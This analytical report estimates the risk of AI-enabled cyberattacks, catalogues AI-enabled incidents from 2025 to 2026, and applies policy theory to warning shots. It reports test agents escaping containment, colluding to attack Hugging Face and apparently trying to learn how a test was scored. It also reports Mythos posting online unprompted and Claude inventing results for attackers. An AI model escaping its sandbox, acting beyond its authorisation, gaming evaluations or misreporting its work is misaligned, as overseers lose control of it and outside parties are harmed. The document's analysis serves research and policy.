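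The WannaCry estimate is weaker. Researchers had found that the attack cost English hospitals about £6 million, and Halstead and Righetti extrapolated from that to the world economy. For an upper limit, they assumed that each infected computer cost about $17,000, as in NotPetya, which gives roughly $4 billion.

Both worms were damaging events by the thresholds in the first section, but neither came close to a $100 billion catastrophe. Both could have been worse. A researcher triggered WannaCry's kill switch by chance on the first day, NotPetya's makers had aimed it at one country, and Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that both worms exploited. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion in 2017.

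Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the cost of a worm today, based on a Lloyd's (2019) estimate and on improvements in security since then. Lloyd's, an insurer, put the cost of three hypothetical worm attacks at $85 billion to $193 billion. Simple extrapolation gives much larger numbers. For example, WannaCry would have cost $674 billion if it had kept spreading at its initial rate for another ten hours and damage had grown in step with infections. Halstead and Righetti reject such figures because defenders would have disconnected their systems as the worm spread, and because a company that has already shut down after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less when the rest fail.

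### The risk from AI-enabled worms

For each type of attacker, Halstead and Righetti multiply three numbers:

expected damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the chance that the attacker could make a destructive worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker of that type would release it. If capability is 50%, willingness is 20% and the worm would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year.

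The model combines several types of attacker by calculating the chance that none of them attacks and subtracting it from one. Yearly chances of 10%, 5% and 2% give 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 16%. The calculation covers only the first major worm, because that attack could frighten people into improving their security or inspire others to copy it.

The model treats all attackers of one type as equally capable, which can distort its estimates. Suppose AI gives the necessary skill to a quarter of lone professionals, and there is an 85% chance that at least one lone professional is willing to attack. Multiplying the two gives a 21% chance that someone is both skilled and willing. But if there are thousands of lone professionals, each equally and independently likely to be willing, the chance that at least one of the skilled quarter is willing is about 38%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge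 that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

They identify the main bottleneck as writing an exploit that can spread through very widely used software without any action by its victims. Survey respondents gave a lone professional almost no chance of doing this within a year, and gave the most capable states about a 95% chance. Governments also pay millions of dollars for such exploits, which suggests that few hackers can write them.

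Events in 2017 accidentally tested the idea. The NSA had secretly developed exploits of this kind, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them. By the end of June, North Korea had used them in WannaCry and Russia had used them in NotPetya.

The same events are also evidence that the bottleneck isn't the only obstacle. Anyone could download the leaked exploits, including the hobbyists and lone professionals thought to be willing to cause destruction, but only governments turned them into major worms. Halstead and Righetti reply that the exploits were useful for only about three months, until most people had installed the patches. But even with a suitable exploit and a year to work, the median superforecaster they surveyed gave a lone professional a 7% chance of completing the other steps, and the median expert gave 0%. An AI that could write the exploit would probably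 help with those steps too, which makes the experience of 2017 less reassuring.

The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had removed the bottleneck, so that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone could write such exploits after three months of full-time effort, using an open-weight model with no safeguards. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, about 3.5 times their estimate without better AI. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times their estimate without it. Halstead and Righetti's model implies that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

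The disagreement between experts and superforecasters is almost as large as the estimated effect of AI. Only 21 people answered the survey's first wave, which included the question about $10 billion worms, and only 17 answered the second, including just four security experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Nobody will be able to score most of the answers, because they concern a hypothetical AI. The numbers are best read as a sign that informed people expect a several-fold increase.

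They are also conditional on AI removing the bottleneck. When the report appeared in July 2026, Halstead and Righetti did not think this had happened, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards against hacking. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would remove the bottleneck.

### Why $10 billion is easier than $100 billion

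Blackouts are the cyberattack scenario that officials describe most often. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid* (July 2026) estimates that attackers would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is around 10,000 times the disruption caused by the most disruptive cyberattack on a power grid so far.

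The report considers two ways of doing this: damaging critical equipment, and setting off a cascade of failures that attackers then prolong. Neither has a single technical bottleneck like the one for worms. Attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, so an AI model that was very good at writing exploits would solve only part of the problem.

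GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one. The $100 billion estimate works out at about $140 per person per day. At that rate, a $10 billion blackout could affect 10 million people for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. Real costs would not scale in exact proportion, since food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel as a blackout goes on. But the smaller attack would need fewer targets, and the attackers would not have to keep control for as long while engineers tried to restore power.

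An AI that could guide unskilled people through a $100 billion attack on the grid would probably be dangerous in other ways too, and GovAI expects the risks in other fields to be more serious. By the time a small group could carry out such an attack, some other AI disaster might already have happened. The most capable states may be able to attack the grid on this scale without AI, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside wartime.

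Ordinary cybercrime probably costs more each year than either attack would. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That includes around $100 billion of extra spending on defence. If AI raised the total by 20%, it would add about $100 billion of harm a year, spread over many frauds and thefts.

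Even a single incident can cost billions without seeming like a disaster. CSIS's *Who Pays* gives figures for the data breach at Equifax, an American credit company, that add up to at least $1.8 billion, more than half of it for court-ordered security improvements. An attack that cost the same amount by shutting down hospitals would be much more likely to alarm people about AI.

### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came

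During the decades of false alarms mentioned in the first section, officials often warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in 1941. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the phrase through American debate from 1991 to 2016. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), they explain that its meaning barely changed in 25 years. Officials kept warning that attacks on critical infrastructure would cause catastrophic physical damage, often with little evidence about who would carry them out, and journalists repeated the warnings uncritically.

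Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, is the best-known user of the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor". *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020) quotes his 2012 warning of an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life". He repeated the warning in 2019, and in 2026 he told Axios that AI tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country".

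In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, John Robb, a former air force pilot who writes about warfare, said the phrase was a way to get money for military and cybersecurity budgets. James Lewis, a security specialist at a Washington research institute, said in the same article that it was hard to think of a cyberattack that could kill a lot of people.

Others thought the warnings did harm by directing attention to the wrong danger. Russia's interference in the 2016 US election looked nothing like an attack on a power station. Lewis later compared America's focus on protecting infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. Quartz's *The threat of a cyber Pearl Harbor is a red herring* similarly argues that businesses suffer mostly from small intrusions that the public never sees.

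These failed predictions are only weak evidence against a modest yearly risk. If such an attack had a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of going 35 years without one would be about 50%.

Several things have changed since the early warnings. WannaCry and NotPetya showed that one piece of software can do billions of dollars of damage in days. AI models can now write exploits in addition to finding flaws. The early warnings were often vague about who would attack, but Halstead and Righetti identify a large group of people who once released destructive worms and might do so again if AI restored their ability.

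Many obstacles to destructive cyberattacks remain. States still fear retaliation, criminals can still make more money from quiet theft than from destruction, and breaking physical equipment still takes far more than code. Better defences have also made worms harder to spread. AI makes another NotPetya more likely, but it does much less to bring about the long blackout or mass deaths that officials have predicted since the 1990s.

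### The rivals for first place

A cyberattack could be fairly unlikely in any given year and still come before other AI disasters, if those are even less likely. An error by AI that helps run critical infrastructure could come first instead. Forecasters on the LEAP panel named such errors as often as cyberattacks. An error requires neither a willing attacker nor a powerful exploit. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. Neither AI nor an attacker caused the failure, but it showed how far a single mistake can spread when many organisations depend on the same software.

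AI can cause a failure like that only after organisations give it control over important systems or let it change widely used software without adequate checks. The rules and integration costs that slow the adoption of AI security tools will probably delay these steps too. Software companies face fewer such obstacles than power stations, so an AI-written update that breaks millions of computers seems more likely to come early than an AI that mismanages the grid.

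It may also be hard to tell an error from an attack. Nakasone told Axios that a state that had already broken into systems essential to food and water supplies could lose control of its AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The experts in that article tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

There are reasons to expect biological misuse later than a serious cyberattack. It requires physical work, which makes it harder to carry out and gives the authorities more chances to notice. Unlike with malware, there is also no large population of hobbyists who have already released dangerous pathogens for fun. Biological misuse is no less dangerous for these reasons, because a disease that spreads between people can kill on a scale that a computer worm almost certainly cannot.

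Military AI could cause deaths sooner than either. Armed forces already have weapons and the authority to use them, so a wrong recommendation from an AI system can kill people without anyone obtaining new materials or breaking into anything. Chatbot output reportedly almost led American troops to board a Chinese ship, an example of how ordinary such a mistake could be. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, described a related danger to Axios, in which AI both carries out and detects cyberattacks and people trust its reports enough to order an armed response. Secrecy could delay public recognition of AI's part in a military disaster, so even if such a disaster came first, people might recognise another AI harm before it.

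Whether a cyberattack comes first depends on how people measure harm. If the threshold is $1 billion in losses, a cyberattack is a strong candidate, because thefts and worms have already caused losses that large and AI plausibly makes both easier. If the threshold is 50 or 100 deaths, a military error or transport accident could reach it in minutes, whereas a cyberattack would have to kill indirectly, for instance by disabling hospitals. A cyberattack that killed few people would have to cost $100 billion, about ten times as much as NotPetya, to meet LEAP's definition of a major harm event.

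## Which AI-enabled cyber incidents have already happened?

Between November 2025 and December 2026, AI companies, security firms and governments disclosed attacks in which AI helped people steal government records, bank card details and cryptocurrency. In other incidents, AI agents got into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

Many similar attacks have probably gone unnoticed. Infobae's *Un único hacker usando IA comercial comprometió la ciberseguridad de 9 agencias* (2026) reports that every AI-driven attack studied by Check Point, a security company, came to light because the attacker made a mistake or an AI company spotted misuse of its model. The victims' own defences revealed none of them. A careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers might leave no sign of AI. According to DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială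 pentru atacuri în masă*, Google found that a spying group that had attacked several American hospitals was running its own model, where no AI company could see it.

Most accounts of the known cases come from companies that sell AI or security products. These companies often hold the only evidence, and alarming findings can help them win customers.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic published the first account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), two months later. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers stole passwords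 and other sensitive data, but Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the damage.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the tasks involved in carrying out the attack. People picked the targets, gave permission to start breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords and chose which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Claude's share of the total time was between 86% and 99%, but the person could have stopped the attack during those few minutes, so time is a poor measure of who controlled it.

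Several security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do so much of what they asked when everyone else struggles to. Other researchers compared Claude to hacking toolkits that have been in use for decades, which are useful but never made attackers much more dangerous. Only a few of the roughly 30 attacks succeeded, so it was also unclear whether the automation had helped or whether traditional methods would have worked better.

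Academics also disagreed, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model" in which AI worked under human direction, and thought existing scripts could have saved as much effort. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that AI had largely coordinated them.

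Claude's errors are a better reason than the campaign's low success rate to doubt that AI did 80–90% of the work, since a highly automated attack can still be ineffective. Anthropic admits that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic inferred the AI's share partly from the speed and volume of requests, which wouldn't show any checking that people did elsewhere. Only Anthropic has the full records, so outsiders can't verify the estimate. Later incidents make it more plausible that AI could do most of the work in a campaign like this, but they don't confirm the 80–90% figure.

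### Mexican agencies and a water utility

Hackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that had recovered the attackers' files, disclosed the breaches in late February and published a technical report in April. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data and produced 2,597 reports on 305 government servers.

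The attackers sent more than 1,000 written requests, which led to more than 5,000 commands, or roughly five per request. People were therefore still steering the models regularly. Live Science describes the attackers as a small group, while The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports Check Point's view that one person acted alone. Nobody has publicly identified who was responsible. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

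Gambit counted 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and several million property records among the stolen data. Check Point put the total at 400 million. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of the tax records must be duplicates or belong to companies, people abroad or people who have died.

Mexico's tax authority, its electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, all alleged victims, denied any breach, according to SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*. Gambit's files are good evidence of what the attackers asked AI to do but weaker evidence of how much they stole, because AI wrote many of the files and Claude had exaggerated its results in the GTG-1002 campaign.

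One target was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Gambit asked the security company Dragos to examine that part of the campaign, and Dragos published its findings in *AI in the Breach*. In January 2026, after the attacker had entered the utility's office network, Claude surveyed the network and picked out a system connected to the industrial equipment. The attacker had not asked for such a target and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude tried to get into that system but failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment.

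This was still misuse, because the attacker had ordered a broad search and Claude's suggestion served the attacker's purpose. But the case shows that AI can turn a data theft into an attempted attack on a water supply, even if the thief never planned one. Dragos warned against reading much more into it. Claude used well-known techniques, and Dragos had not seen any attackers whose AI could disrupt infrastructure by itself.

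### Cheaper and more automated attacks

Attackers with less skill or money have also used AI to reach many victims. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* mentions a Russian-speaking attacker, identified by Amazon, who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. DCNews, citing a Google report, describes a separate case in which an automated system stole thousands of login details in six hours.

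Gambit also uncovered a campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker in September 2026. According to El Balad's *مخترق صيني يستخدم وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي لاختراق أكثر من 100 شركة*, the hacker targeted up to 100 organisations in five days and accessed the details of more than 600,000 credit cards. The hacker combined the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi with an older version of Claude. Gambit found that the hacker broke into at least 30 websites and estimated the cost at about $8,000, or at most about $270 per website. It is unclear how many of the other attempts succeeded.

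Ransomware attackers use AI as well, including an actor known as JadePuffer and the people behind the 14-minute robbery described in the first section.

In November 2026, Google reported what it considered the first attack in which AI found and exploited vulnerabilities without human intervention. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* explains that Google found the AI system on a server its operator had left exposed. The operator, apparently a Russian speaker, seemed interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server already held data stolen from victims, according to Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi*.

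Anthropic had claimed a similar first a year earlier, but GTG-1002's operators approved each major step. Anthropic had also described Claude's invented results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If Google is right, somebody overcame that obstacle within a year, at least against ordinary websites. Google's evidence comes largely from the attacker's own server, so it is strong evidence of what the system could do but weaker evidence of how often it worked unaided. This was misuse with very little human supervision. People built the system and apparently chose what kind of website to attack, and nothing in Google's findings suggests that the AI defied its operator.

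### The Binance theft

The most costly incident is also one where AI's importance is especially uncertain. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the initial report that the company published five days later. The attackers deceived an employee and took over his computer. They then used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two other engineers' devices, through which they eventually reached the company's funds.

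The FBI linked the theft to North Korea. North Korea denied it, and President Trump initially said the United States did not know who was responsible. Some security experts told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz (*Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era*) that North Korean hackers could probably have carried out the theft without AI. The hackers' earlier theft from another exchange, Bybit, supports this view.

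An incident can still count as AI-enabled if the attackers had other options. Binance says its AI tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to others, which was an important step. But its initial report left open how much the tool did by itself and how much the attackers did through it. The theft is best treated as a borderline case until investigators publish more.

Binance said it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves roughly $3.5 billion unrecovered. The analytics firm TRM Labs calculated that the thieves had already moved $2.4 billion to where no company could freeze it. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

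### AI agents acting without permission

The clearest case of loss of control is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Early coverage, such as SecurityWeek's *For Some, So-Called ‘Skynet Day’ Came too Close to Sci-Fi*, described a single rogue agent. The scale became clear only in late August, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed more at learning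 how the test was scored than at stealing the answers.

People disagree mainly about what the incident means. SecurityWeek quotes Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests for dangerous capabilities, calling it "the first true AI safety incident". Others took it as a sign that companies needed better defensive engineering. Both views fit METR's findings. Better barriers might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI had not predicted that hundreds of them would cooperate to attack an outside company. The known harm was small compared with the Mexican breaches or the Binance theft.

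In 2026, agents also acted without authorisation on a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents that occurred during tests. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), two senators cited a finding by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, that a Chinese-developed Qwen model had attempted an unauthorised connection to a server in China during a security test. The senators acknowledged that this did not establish deliberate malicious behaviour.

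Reports of unauthorised agents at American banks are harder to classify. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* describes banks blocking AI agents that logged in to customers' accounts in October 2026. Some customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords, so these customers had authorised the access but the banks had not. An agent that checks a balance for its owner may break the bank's rules, but its owner hasn't lost control of it. The owner would have lost control if the agent transferred money it was never asked to move.

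There is little evidence that agents have gone this far. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Reuters confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but the claim that some agents had exceeded their instructions came from Axios. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The head of the brokerage Charles Schwab said it blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week.

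### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, AI contributed to widespread disruption without being used in an attack. Researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had used AI models in August to find critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October. *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline while they installed it.

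The researchers had kept the flaws private for about two months while PHP's developers prepared the patch. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports that the developers released the patch a day early because information had started to spread online and Calif had accidentally published a demonstration.

AI models made it much easier to prove that attackers could use the PHP flaws. In Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026), Wiz says that the flaws were decades old, but that proving they could be exploited took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage.

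What attackers did with the flaws is less clear. Singapore's cybersecurity agency cited reports of widespread attempts to exploit them. Australia's agency said it was not aware of any active exploitation, and the director of the PHP Foundation said on the day of the patch that there was no evidence of working exploits. These statements may all have been accurate at the time, since attempts can fail and the situation was changing by the hour. But they do not support the Hindustan Times headline, which presented exploitation by AI-powered hackers as fact.

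The shutdowns affected government sites in several countries, the websites of some Dutch hospitals, and parts of Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered* reports that several organisations went offline as a precaution. Some Australian government sites came back soon afterwards. Most of the known disruption came from website owners protecting themselves. The episode counts as an AI-enabled incident only because AI's discovery of the PHP flaws led to the disruption.

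### The Japanese data breaches

A series of breaches in Japan in 2026 exposed the personal data of millions of people. The car-sharing service Times Car reported a leak affecting 6.6 million accounts, and the railway company JR East warned of a possible leak of 1.67 million email addresses. NDTV Profit's *Millions Of Records, Dozens Of Companies* (2026) reports that a ransomware attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier affected 495 client companies and local governments.

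Counts of the attacks differ on how sudden the increase was. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* (2026) cites a study that found more than 500 cases by early October, compared with 473 in all of 2025 and 503 in 2024. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 650, nearly 40% more than in 2025. The Japanese IT company Macnica counted 119 attacks by 6 October, already well above its total of 86 for 2025. Of those 119 attacks, 68% had occurred since July, which implies that attacks were about four times as frequent as in the first half of the year.

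There is direct evidence that attackers used AI in some of the attacks. ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026) reports that Japan's computer emergency response centre examined servers used by attackers and found that the attackers had used AI tools to look for known vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *Japan to set up ‘cyber rescue team’ after wave of attacks* reports that a security firm belonging to the Japanese company GMO Internet Group said attackers had used Artex, a Chinese AI tool, in several of the hacks.

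But evidence from several attacks doesn't show what caused the whole wave. In October, UA.NEWS's *Japan has declared a state of emergency in cyberspace* relayed a Financial Times report that nobody had yet established a direct link between the wave and AI. Attacks rose most sharply in the months when AI tools were improving, which makes a connection plausible, but Japan's ageing computer systems may have attracted attackers anyway. For now, it is reasonable to call some of the Japanese breaches AI-enabled and leave the rest unclassified. The senators went further in their letter, listing the breaches among threats "bolstered by the power of AI".

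### Harm by December 2026

No deaths from these incidents had been reported by December 2026. AI-enabled attackers had not caused a long blackout or cut off a city's water, and the attempt on the Monterrey utility failed. The PHP shutdowns affected many countries, but mostly websites. The ransomware attack on IDC Frontier disrupted services, but nobody has shown that AI played a part. US officials blamed ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks, for the outages of November 2026.

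Binance is the only case with reported losses in the billions. Even the $2.4 billion that TRM Labs considers unrecoverable would make it a damaging event. Whether it is also the first damaging AI event depends on how much the AI tool contributed. The Mexican breaches may also be expensive, since Gambit expected recovery to take weeks to months, but there is no reliable estimate of their cost. Gambit also thought the attackers could just as easily have deleted the data, which would have done much more harm with the same level of AI involvement.

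The table lists the main incidents roughly from the least AI involvement to the most.

| Incident | AI's part | Reported harm | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese breaches, 2026 | Helped attackers in some cases | Data of millions of customers exposed | How many attacks involved AI |
| Binance, October 2026 | The victim's own AI tool helped the thieves reach other devices | $6.3 billion stolen, about $2.85 billion of it frozen or intercepted | How much the tool contributed |
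| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Helped researchers find the flaws | Websites offline in many countries | Whether attackers succeeded in using the flaws |
| Chinese-speaking hacker, September 2026 | Automated several stages of the attacks | Over 600,000 card records accessed | How many of up to 100 targets the hacker breached |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | About 75% of remote activity | Hundreds of millions of records reportedly stolen | Three supposed victims deny a breach |
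| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Picked out the industrial system and tried to enter it | Office network breached, but no known access to industrial equipment | Who the attacker was |
| GTG-1002, disclosed November 2025 | 80–90% of tactical work, on Anthropic's estimate | A handful of organisations breached | Whether the estimate is right |
| French websites, disclosed November 2026 | Found and exploited flaws without human intervention | Data stolen from an unknown number of victims | How often the system worked unaided |
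| Agents at US banks, October 2026 | Logged in, often with customers' permission | No confirmed losses | Whether any agent exceeded its instructions |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 agents attacked without authorisation | A company's servers breached | What the incident implies about more capable AI |

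## What makes an incident change minds about AI?

The theft of records from nine Mexican agencies brought little reaction in Washington, while a break-in at one AI company led members of Congress to demand answers. Political scientists have long studied why some events lead to new policy when most do not.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. He described three processes that run mostly independently of one another:

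- **Problems:** Officials come to see a situation as something the government should fix.
- **Policies:** Specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics:** Elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window is a short period in which a measure that was politically infeasible can be adopted. A crisis or a change in politics can open one, and advocates then try to present their existing proposal as the solution. If no workable proposal exists, or the people in office don't want one, the window closes without a change in policy.

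A cyberattack that caused a blackout would create a problem without determining the policy response. People who favour backup systems, sanctions on a foreign government or licences for frontier AI models could all present their proposals as the solution.

Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better policy, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

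Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examines when governments learn from disasters. In his model, an event draws attention, interested groups mobilise, people debate what went wrong, and the government adopts a policy that reflects the debate. He found that learning was most likely when an event led to serious discussion of ideas as well as more attention. Governments can also change policy without learning, for instance by passing a measure that has little to do with the cause of the disaster.

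Many AI incidents don't fit Birkland's definition because the public learns about them late. Anthropic knew about the GTG-1002 spying campaign for two months before announcing it. Nobody can postpone the news of an earthquake, but a company that discovers an AI-enabled break-in often decides when to disclose it and how alarming to make it sound.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026, supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. They applied seven of the criteria to several kinds of event, including a cyberattack that uses AI to disrupt critical infrastructure.

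| Criterion | What it requires | Their view of an infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Plausible, given the many targets and attackers' existing use of AI, though defences may improve |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger danger | Considered together with likelihood |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Easily met, because people lose a service they depend on |
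| Sudden | The effects arrive within a short time | Doubtful if attacks become worse gradually |
| Unexpected | People have to rethink what they believed | Doubtful, because experts have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI was a cause | Probably met, because attackers will almost certainly use AI |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, because people may blame a foreign enemy or call for AI defences |
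| Response available | A suitable policy is ready and has advocates | Not assessed, on the grounds that it depends little on the type of event |

They concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments should act now. Because they already want a halt, they have a reason to discourage waiting, but their criteria are also useful to people who don't share that goal.

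They support their judgement about visceral events by comparing two attacks that predate capable AI agents. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. That attack was more sophisticated, but it made little impression outside the security community. Disruption to everyday life does seem to matter more than technical skill, but the American shortage also lasted longer and affected people in the country whose reaction is being measured.

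They are too optimistic about attribution. They expect investigators to detect autonomous AI fairly easily, and point to the speed of the attackers' work in Mexico. But the known cases are, by definition, the ones somebody detected. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and when they published the criteria, nobody had confirmed whether AI contributed. Even if nearly every attacker soon uses AI for something, that won't show that AI made a material difference.

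Whether an attack is unexpected depends on the observer. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, most Americans had some idea of Soviet technical progress, yet the launch still shocked them. A long blackout could also shock people who had heard decades of warnings about one. Such alarm can lead to a race. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had put billions of dollars into education so that the United States could catch up.

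Leaving out the availability of a response is harder to defend. A proposal to license frontier models may be equally well drafted whichever incident occurs, but it fits an escape by a company's AI agents much better than it fits a criminal gang's attack on a hospital. Kingdon's theory suggests that this fit is one of the main things advocates need.

### Why people noticed Hugging Face

Most of the incidents in the previous section drew much less attention than the break-in at Hugging Face. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, asks why. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. The essay describes these officials' surprise as puzzling because AI systems had already done most of what alarmed them.

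In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Mythos escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. On 1 July, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker whose operation appeared to be fully automated. Few people noticed either. The Mexican breaches affected far more people than the Hugging Face attack, but they also received little attention in American AI policy.

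According to the essay, presentation probably made much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that the incidents in July mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had described Mythos's escape deep inside a 244-page document, lesser-known security companies had supplied the details about Mexico, and only specialist publications had covered JadePuffer.

GTG-1002 doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic published a report on it and newspapers put the story on their front pages, but within a month the urgency was gone. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. An announcement from a leading AI company evidently isn't enough to keep people's attention.

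Another possible explanation is that no human attacker was involved. People can blame criminals or spies for attacks they carry out with AI, but when an AI system breaks into a company by itself, the blame shifts to its developer. Nobody had directed Mythos to post on the web either, yet that incident was largely ignored.

| Incident | Did the AI developer publicise it? | Did a person direct the attack? | Was there an outside victim? | Reaction in Washington |
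|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Brief |
| Mythos test escape | Only within a long document | No | No known victim | Little |
| Mexican agencies | No dedicated report | Yes | Yes | Little |
| JadePuffer | No | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Yes | Demands for information from Congress and the states |

Each feature of the Hugging Face incident also appears in an incident that people ignored or soon forgot. The combination may have mattered, but five cases are too few to establish that, especially since the incidents differed in other ways. OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown vulnerability, and according to the essay, this may partly explain why officials focused on OpenAI. Anthropic then announced three similar incidents of its own, so the Hugging Face incident no longer looked like a freak accident.

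The reaction was probably also stronger because American officials had someone to question. They could summon the head of OpenAI, whereas JadePuffer's operators were unknown and the people whose records were stolen in Mexico were not American citizens. This explains the reaction at least as well as who told the story does.

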